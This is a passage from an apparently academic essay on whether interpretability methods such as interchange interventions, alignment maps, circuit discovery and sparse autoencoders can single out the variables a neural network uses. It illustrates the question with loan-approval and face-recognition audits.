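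Casini and colleagues offer a test that needs less prior knowledge. It applies when two variables are independent of each other but both related to a third, and become related to each other once the third is known. The third could then be either their common effect or a mixture like total cholesterol. A common effect normally has some variation of its own, whereas total cholesterol varies only because LDL and HDL do. Statistical methods can sometimes separate these sources of variation, and so detect the mixture even if LDL and HDL have not yet been identified. The test requires data on the effects of both components, and it assumes that the sources are independent. That assumption is doubtful inside a trained network, because every internal value depends on the same input.

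Rice objects that Woodward's criteria help only people who want causal explanations, and that appeals to natural variables rarely help. The philosopher Robert Batterman, for instance, uses a theorem in physics to argue that certain intermediate-scale quantities are natural kinds, but most sciences have no such theorem. Rice proposes that researchers begin with variables that they can measure and that their modelling techniques can handle. They would then use other considerations to choose among the variables left by this "tyranny of availability".

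These constraints apply before the causal structure is known, but they can lead researchers to a bad variable. For example, researchers studied total cholesterol because their test measured LDL and HDL together. Rice's advice is better as a warning about how to describe results. An explanation in terms of a sparse autoencoder's directions, for instance, is at most the best explanation that could be given in terms of those directions.

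McDonald's conditions for an apt model leave a similar gap. Some philosophers also require that a model represent only serious possibilities. This would rule out a model in which the Queen's failure to water a stranger's plants causes their death. But if people's interests determine which possibilities are serious, those interests also help determine what counts as an actual cause. One can accept this and still hold that the underlying dependencies are objective.

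### When the question names the variable

Perhaps the auditor can avoid all this, because the question often includes the variable. Someone who asks whether Robert's age mattered has already chosen age as the variable, and if the application form includes age, testing altered applications is enough to answer the question.

This is a good reply for input features, provided that the question is about the entry itself. A system could ignore the age entry and respond to the year in which the applicant opened a first bank account. An auditor who tested only the age entry would find no effect of age. Someone would have to think of the substitute or search the other features for it.

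In Chang's face-recognition example, the input has no entry for gender. An auditor who asks about gender still has to identify which differences between photographs should count as differences in gender, and which internal state of the network, if any, represents gender.

Suppose that the system accepts a face if its score is at least 0.6, and that, unknown to the auditor,

score = 0.3 + 0.2 × (broad jaw) + 0.2 × (short hair)

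where each feature is 1 or 0. A woman with a narrow jaw and long hair scores 0.3, and the system rejects her. Would it have accepted her if she had been a man? An editor who broadens the jaw and leaves the hair alone raises the score to 0.5, so the answer is no. An editor who also shortens the hair, because most men in the data have short hair, raises it to 0.7, and the answer is yes. A third auditor might look for an internal state that carries the network's own classification of the face as male or female, and overwrite that. In this system there is no such state to find, although its acceptance rates for men and women could differ greatly.

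Dong describes a similar ambiguity in the effect of sex on a student's choice of subject. The total effect includes the influence of sex through other people's biases, which the direct effect excludes. Dong suspects that existing data cannot identify the direct effect, because all of the data come from societies with such biases. The auditor has an advantage because both edited photographs are easy to make. The auditor has to decide whether the complaint is about face shape alone or about everything that tends to distinguish men from women in photographs.

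An older objection to treating gender as a cause comes from the statistician Paul Holland, who held that only treatments, such as drugs or diets, can be causes, because nobody can change an attribute like sex without changing much else about the person. Pearl rejects this restriction in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, arguing that manipulations are merely convenient ways to study nature and that causal relations exist independently of them. The auditor need not take sides, because editing a photograph is a treatment by Holland's standard, and its effect on the system is definite once someone has specified the edit.

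### Counterfactuals about concepts

Researchers have recently tried to answer such questions in terms of concepts instead of pixels. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, in *From Black-box to Causal-box* (2025), study classifiers that predict whether people will find a face attractive. They ask when data alone are enough to answer a question like "would the prediction have been the same if this person had not smiled?" They call a class of models causally interpretable for a question if any two models in the class that fit the data equally well give the same answer.

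They prove that classifiers that work directly from pixels are never causally interpretable in this sense. In their example, smiling always occurs together with some unrecorded factor that also affects the image. One classifier responds to the smile and another to the unrecorded factor. The two agree on every photograph in the data, but if a person in one of them had not smiled, the first classifier's prediction would have changed and the second's would not have.

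Predicting from labelled concepts does not automatically help. Suppose a classifier uses gender, smiling and high cheekbones, and smiling affects whether the cheekbones look high. What the classifier would have predicted without the smile depends on how the cheekbones would have looked. Two models that fit the same data put the probability of an "attractive" verdict at 0.2 and 0.5.

The remedy is to leave cheekbones out of the model's inputs. Hwang and colleagues prove that a model's answers to questions about a set of concepts are consistent if and only if it predicts using only those concepts and others that they do not affect. For a question about smiling, the model can use gender and smiling but not cheekbones, which smiling affects. For a question about gender, it can use all three, because in their example gender affects neither of the other concepts. The modeller needs to know only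 what the concepts in the question affect, not the whole causal graph. The restriction reduces accuracy because it excludes some informative features, and Hwang and colleagues identify the largest set of features the model can keep.

This helps a bank or hospital that is designing a new system. It requires less causal knowledge than Chang assumes, but people still have to choose the concepts, obtain labels for every image and know which concepts affect which. For an auditor of an existing network, the result is mostly a warning. The auditor can run the network on an edited photograph, which gives more evidence than the original data, but has to decide what else about the face should change when the smile disappears. Replacing the network with an interpretable one would not explain how the original made its decisions.

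### Interventions on several variables

Chang also argues that even if we knew which pixels or neurons encode gender, we could not intervene on them, because Pearl defines intervention only for a single node. This is a mistake. Pearl's 2000 book, which Chang cites, introduces intervention with one variable but defines the altered model for any set of variables. Spirtes and Scheines also allow manipulations of any subset of variables, and the Halpern–Pearl definitions of actual cause need such interventions to handle Robert's age and income together.

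Chang takes a sound point from Rachael Briggs's 2012 paper on interventionist counterfactuals, but the problem it identifies comes from the logical form of the counterfactual, specifically the word "or", and not from the number of variables. The loan applicant has a low income and a poor credit score. "If both had been high" describes one intervention on two variables, and the system would have approved the loan. "If at least one had been high" describes three possible interventions. Raising only the income or only the credit score leaves the refusal in place, while raising both leads to approval.

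Spirtes gives a version with a single variable. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, and let C be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. If A and B are both 0, setting C to 1 could mean changing A or changing B, and C gives no reason to prefer either. A model that contains only C doesn't show this ambiguity, just as a model that contains only total cholesterol doesn't.

Gender in a photograph has the same form. Any of a vast number of pixel arrangements would make "if the picture had shown a man" true, including the two edits above. Someone could require the same result under every arrangement, which is close to the consistency condition of Rubenstein and colleagues, but this will often yield no answer because some arrangements that show a man also change the lighting or the expression. Specifying which arrangement is meant gives a definite answer to a narrower question.

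### Questions that name no variable

A question therefore avoids the circularity to the extent that it specifies what should change. "Would a different age on the form have changed the result?" avoids it completely. "Would the result have changed if this photograph had shown a broader jaw and the same hair?" avoids it once someone has edited the photograph. "Did gender matter?" avoids it only after the auditor has chosen among several such edits, and a different choice may give a different answer.

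Chang lists four purposes of explanation, drawn from a survey of the field: to justify a decision, to control a system, to improve it, and to discover something about the world. When the purpose is justification, a variable is often known in advance, because laws and complainants name the characteristics that a system must not use. Someone who wants to improve a system usually knows only that it makes mistakes. A chess player who wants to learn why a program moved its pawn can give the investigator the board and the move, but not the idea that connects them.

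## Whether tests single out one set of variables

An auditor who guesses variables, or extracts them with an algorithm, relies on tests to reject the wrong ones. If two sets pass every test, the auditor can't tell which one the network uses. Biologists face the same problem with brains, but an auditor can record and overwrite every state of a network, so one might expect tests to eliminate all but one set.

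### Several perfect explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports an exhaustive search for rival explanations. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs, x and y, is true. A network could compute this in more than one way. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately for "x without y" and "y without x".

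The researchers tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions on every group of neurons. Both reached 100% accuracy, each at several places in the network. The researchers then worked in the opposite direction, looking first for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and then for logic gates that matched the neurons in each circuit. Many circuits made no mistakes, and each of these had several consistent interpretations.

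Two explanations can differ without conflicting, as when one describes neurons and the other describes concepts. The researchers excluded such cases by fixing both the behaviour to be explained and the standard for a valid explanation. The remaining explanations conflict because they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

A wrong hypothesis has few chances to fail in this example, though, because "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, which give 16 pairs of base and source. A larger task allows many more tests, but a larger network also has many more places where a wrong hypothesis could fit by accident.

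### A theorem about unrestricted alignment maps

That search covered only groups of whole neurons. Distributed alignment search also allows rotations, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any translation of the internal states that loses no information. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

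- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different internal states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network is big enough for the algorithm, with a separate coordinate for each variable, in the right order, and at least one left over in each layer.
- The network gives the right output for every input.

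These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers, the networks behind language models, if their weights are random and rounding is ignored. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network and found no two that produced the same internal state. The third assumption can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

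The proof constructs the alignment map one layer at a time:

1. Translate every internal state that an input can produce into new coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate on its own identifies the state. This is possible because one can list these states, whereas there are too many real numbers to list.
2. Assign a coordinate to each variable in the algorithm. The coordinate identifies the input, so it also determines what value the variable should have.
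3. An interchange intervention combines coordinates from different inputs, usually in a way that no single input would. For each such combination, work out what output the algorithm predicts.
4. Translate the combination back into an unused internal state that makes the network give this output. There are always enough unused states, because a slight change to a state does not change the output, and so infinitely many states lead to each output.

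A small example shows how this works. A network approves a loan if income (I) and credit score (C) are both high. The loan model has P = I AND C and A = P. A rival model first computes D, which is 1 if I and C differ, and then A = I AND NOT D. Both give the right decision for all four kinds of applicant:

| Applicant | I | C | P | D | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
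| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Approve |

If the map translates the internal state for applicant k into the coordinates (k, k), the first coordinate identifies the applicant, so it can stand for P or for D. Copying the first coordinate from applicant 4 to applicant 1 gives (4, 1), which no applicant produces. The loan model predicts approval, because P is 1 for applicant 4. The rival predicts refusal, because D is 0 for applicant 4 and applicant 1 still has a low income.

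Someone who favours the loan model can translate (4, 1) back into an unused state from which the network approves, while someone who favours the rival can choose a state from which it refuses. Only 4 of the 16 combinations occur naturally, so each person can choose states for the other 12 that fit their model, and both models then pass every test.

The alignment map in this proof already contains the algorithm's predictions. The network only has to provide a different state for each input and some state for each output. So if the map is unrestricted, 100% accuracy is not evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

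### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but a search might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared a search using linear maps, like distributed alignment search, with one using a reversible neural network, a non-linear map that can bend the space of internal states as well as rotate it.

The first task was hierarchical equality, taken from the earlier work on distributed alignment search, in which a network decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons. The second task was indirect object identification. A language model is given a text that introduces two friends, Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed variable records whether the giver is the first or the second of the two friends. The models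 came from Pythia, a family of open language models, and had between 31 million and 410 million weights. Guessing would be right about half the time in either task.

| Network | Linear maps | Non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality, trained | High in early layers, much lower in the third | Nearly perfect in every layer |
| Hierarchical equality, random weights | Lower, rising as training proceeds | Over 80% in the first layer |
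| Largest Pythia model, trained | Close to perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Largest Pythia model, random weights | Far from perfect, rising as training proceeds | 100% |

Only the two larger Pythia models ever learn to identify the indirect object. Yet the non-linear maps matched the algorithm to untrained models of all four sizes with 100% accuracy. An investigator who saw only these scores would conclude that the models were using an algorithm for a task they could not perform. (The search did not always succeed. When the researchers repeated the experiment on five separately trained versions of the largest model, they found no good alignment for one of them.)

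Non-linear maps also obscured where the network carries a variable. With linear maps, accuracy for "the first pair matches" fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests the variable is no longer available there in a simple form. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect everywhere.

In one case, the search did not find a map that the theorem guarantees. The hypothesis that the network carries a plain copy of the first object scored about 50% with every kind of map. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 examples could fit this hypothesis to them with over 99% accuracy, but one trained on 1,280,000 did not exceed 55% even on its training examples. The reversible network was probably too small to represent a map as complicated as the one in the proof, so a hypothesis can fail this test merely because the search was not powerful enough.

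### Circuits that change with the data and the method

Many studies of language models look for circuits instead of alignment maps. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the circuit depends on the details of the search. They tested GPT-2-small and two versions of a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B, on indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and naming a year later than a given one. They measured the overlap between any two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either.

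Repeating the whole search on 100 random resamples of the same data produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.56. Overlap here is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. With newly generated examples or paraphrased prompts, the overlap was about 0.8.

Changing the method's settings had a much larger effect. On the task about years, two variants of one method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in the same Llama model, with only 3 in common. Run on their own, these circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of inputs, so their performance gave no reason to prefer either.

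Méloux and colleagues are cautious about why the results are unstable. Instability would be expected if several circuits fit equally well, but small samples and approximate calculations can also cause it. Some of the variation comes from the network itself. When the researchers calculated effects exactly in GPT-2-small, the effect of a single connection typically varied from input to input by about half its average size. The methods may also have missed the relevant parts of the network. On indirect object identification, the circuits found in the Llama model disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, and circuits that explain a model this poorly can be expected to differ from one another.

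### Features that depend on the size of the autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, recount experiments in which Leask and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, and features of the larger one could be broken down into combinations of features from the smaller one.

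For a bank's network, a small autoencoder might find one feature for missed payments, and a larger one might find separate features for missed rent and missed card payments. An auditor who asks which feature caused a refusal would then get an answer that depends on the autoencoder's size. The sparsity penalty still excludes most rotations, so Lin and Liu go too far when they argue that if no set of features is basic, the decomposition is arbitrary up to rotation. But the results are good evidence against treating the features from any one autoencoder as the network's elementary variables.

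High automatic scores for the features' labels do not help much to single out one set of variables either. Heap and colleagues (2025, cited by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues) found that even random structure can get high scores. For example, a feature that responds to the word "rent" is easy to describe accurately whether or not the network uses it.

### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention in favour of this that a rotation was enough to reveal the algorithm in the hierarchical equality task, and that information a linear map can extract is plausibly easy for later parts of a system to use. Each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the values it receives, so it can extract such a variable in one step. A complicated non-linear map may perform a computation that the network itself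 never performs.

Sutter and colleagues' own results also seem to favour linear maps. As the largest Pythia model trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the most complex non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout. The researchers find this suggestive but say they cannot formalise the intuition. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

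An investigator who considers only linear maps will miss any variable that the network represents in another form. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks that Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so an investigator cannot separate them by picking out a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map, though this may partly be because most researchers have looked only for linear ones.

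Linear maps may also fit the wrong algorithm better than the right one. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a network to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", where each letter stands for a match between two objects. The network could compute "a and b" and "b and c" separately and then combine them, or compute "a or c" first and then combine that with b. Linear maps fitted the method that starts with "a or c" better, especially in the later layers. Yet even a small non-linear map fitted the other method almost perfectly, and fitted the "a or c" method less well in the second layer. The researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that the network may use "a and b" and "b and c" but encode them non-linearly.

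Linear maps do not guarantee a single answer either. Copying whole neurons, which is a special case of a linear intervention, was enough to produce two algorithms that fit the "exclusive or" network perfectly. Lin and Liu also cite Makelov and colleagues (2024), who changed a model's behaviour by altering what looked like the correct direction in its internal states, then got the same change by altering a perpendicular direction. An intervention can have the predicted effect by activating a route that the network does not normally use.

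### Requiring success on new inputs

Testing on sentences that were not used in the search is a common safeguard, but it did not rule out the alignments for untrained Pythia models, which scored 100% on such sentences. However, the same names appeared in the search and test sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, no map worked on the untrained model. On the trained model, non-linear maps were still perfect and linear maps still scored reasonably high. This agrees with the earlier study of Alpaca, in which alignments found in a random network collapsed when the researchers changed the prompt.

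So an auditor should test an alignment on applicants who differ from the earlier ones in ways the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, such as living in a different town. The experiment with names shows that such a test can expose a spurious alignment. However, someone has to decide which differences to try. If the researchers had varied only the objects in the sentences and kept the names, they might not have noticed the problem.

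Success on new inputs also may not distinguish between rival algorithms in a trained network. In the task with a, b and c, the most powerful non-linear maps made both algorithms look almost perfect on examples the search had not used, so the auditor would need another reason to prefer one.

### Stating the assumptions

Every method relies on some assumption about how a network carries its variables, so researchers could at least state that assumption. Lin and Liu want papers that make causal claims to be required to do this. They want researchers to say in the abstract that the claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, researchers would number their assumptions, test each one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. Lin and Liu take the idea from economics, where researchers do not always agree about causes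 but are expected to say what their conclusions depend on.

Their slogan is that "validation is not identification". High interchange intervention accuracy, for instance, shows that an alignment works, but not whether the search has found the network's own variable or a convenient substitute. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions, and eight relied at least partly on a measure of success where an assumption was needed. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such sections, but its coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

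The rule would be easy to follow, although Lin and Liu accept that authors might fill the section with stock phrases. Its main drawback is that the conclusions become conditional. An auditor could report that, assuming the network represents P linearly, it refused the loan because P was 0. Another auditor who made a different assumption could report a different cause, and the rule would give no way to choose between the two reports.

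### Choosing a model for a purpose

Researchers could also accept that several models fit, and use whichever serves their purpose. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues discuss a version of this view that Nanda and colleagues (2025) call pragmatic interpretability. Researchers pick a measurable task that stands in for their ultimate goal and judge a method by how well it performs on that task, without asking whether it has found the network's true variables. A bank that wants to stop its network from refusing reliable tenants can use any set of variables that lets its engineers do so.

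Joshi, Mueller and colleagues answer that success on a substitute task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail at the real goal. They mention detectors built from sparse autoencoder features that stopped working when the data changed. So if the bank's correction has to keep working for next year's applicants, its engineers again need some reason to think they have found the right variables.

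A more serious problem is that people who ask why a decision went against them may get different reasons depending on the model used, and a court might care which is correct even if an engineer doesn't. Applicant 2, for example, has a good credit score and a low income. In the loan model, the refusal results from a low estimate of the applicant's likelihood of repayment. The rival model has no such estimate, and in it the refusal results from the low income and the mismatch between income and credit score.

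Some questions, however, have the same answer whichever model is chosen. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues define a quantity as identifiable if it has the same value in all the models that the evidence cannot distinguish. Both models predict that a higher income would have secured the loan for applicant 2, and their predictions match for every other change to the application. They differ only in their predictions for interventions on P or D. An auditor can therefore report the answer about income without choosing between the models, but should say that the evidence does not establish whether the network estimates likelihood of repayment.

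### Networks whose algorithms are known

The most direct way to check whether a test can identify the right variables is to try it on a network whose algorithm is already known. Sutter and colleagues did this for the task with a, b and c. They trained one network to represent "a and b" and "b and c" in designated neurons of its second layer, and another to represent b and "a or c" there. They then tested both algorithms on each network.

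With linear maps, the algorithm each network had learned scored about 100%, while the rival algorithm scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, these differences almost disappeared. Linear maps can therefore distinguish two algorithms when the network represents its variables in a suitable form. But the training guaranteed that form by assigning each variable to particular neurons, and nobody has done this for a bank's existing network.

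Agreement between independent methods would also be good evidence. The results on circuits are discouraging, because even close variants of one method disagreed. An autoencoder and an alignment search work differently, so if they found the same variable, that would be stronger evidence than agreement between variants of one method. But both usually assume that variables are directions in a network's activity, so they could agree because they share a mistake.

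Predictions about new kinds of intervention are less likely to come true by accident. Suppose the bank's network also displays an estimated default risk to staff. An auditor finds an alignment for P using only approvals and refusals, keeps it fixed, and predicts that setting P to 1 will also lower the displayed risk. An alignment that only picks out states leading to approval gives no reason to expect this. Feucht and colleagues came close to such a test when they copied Llama's state from a plain sum into a question about months, but their success cannot rule out a method that nobody has thought of.
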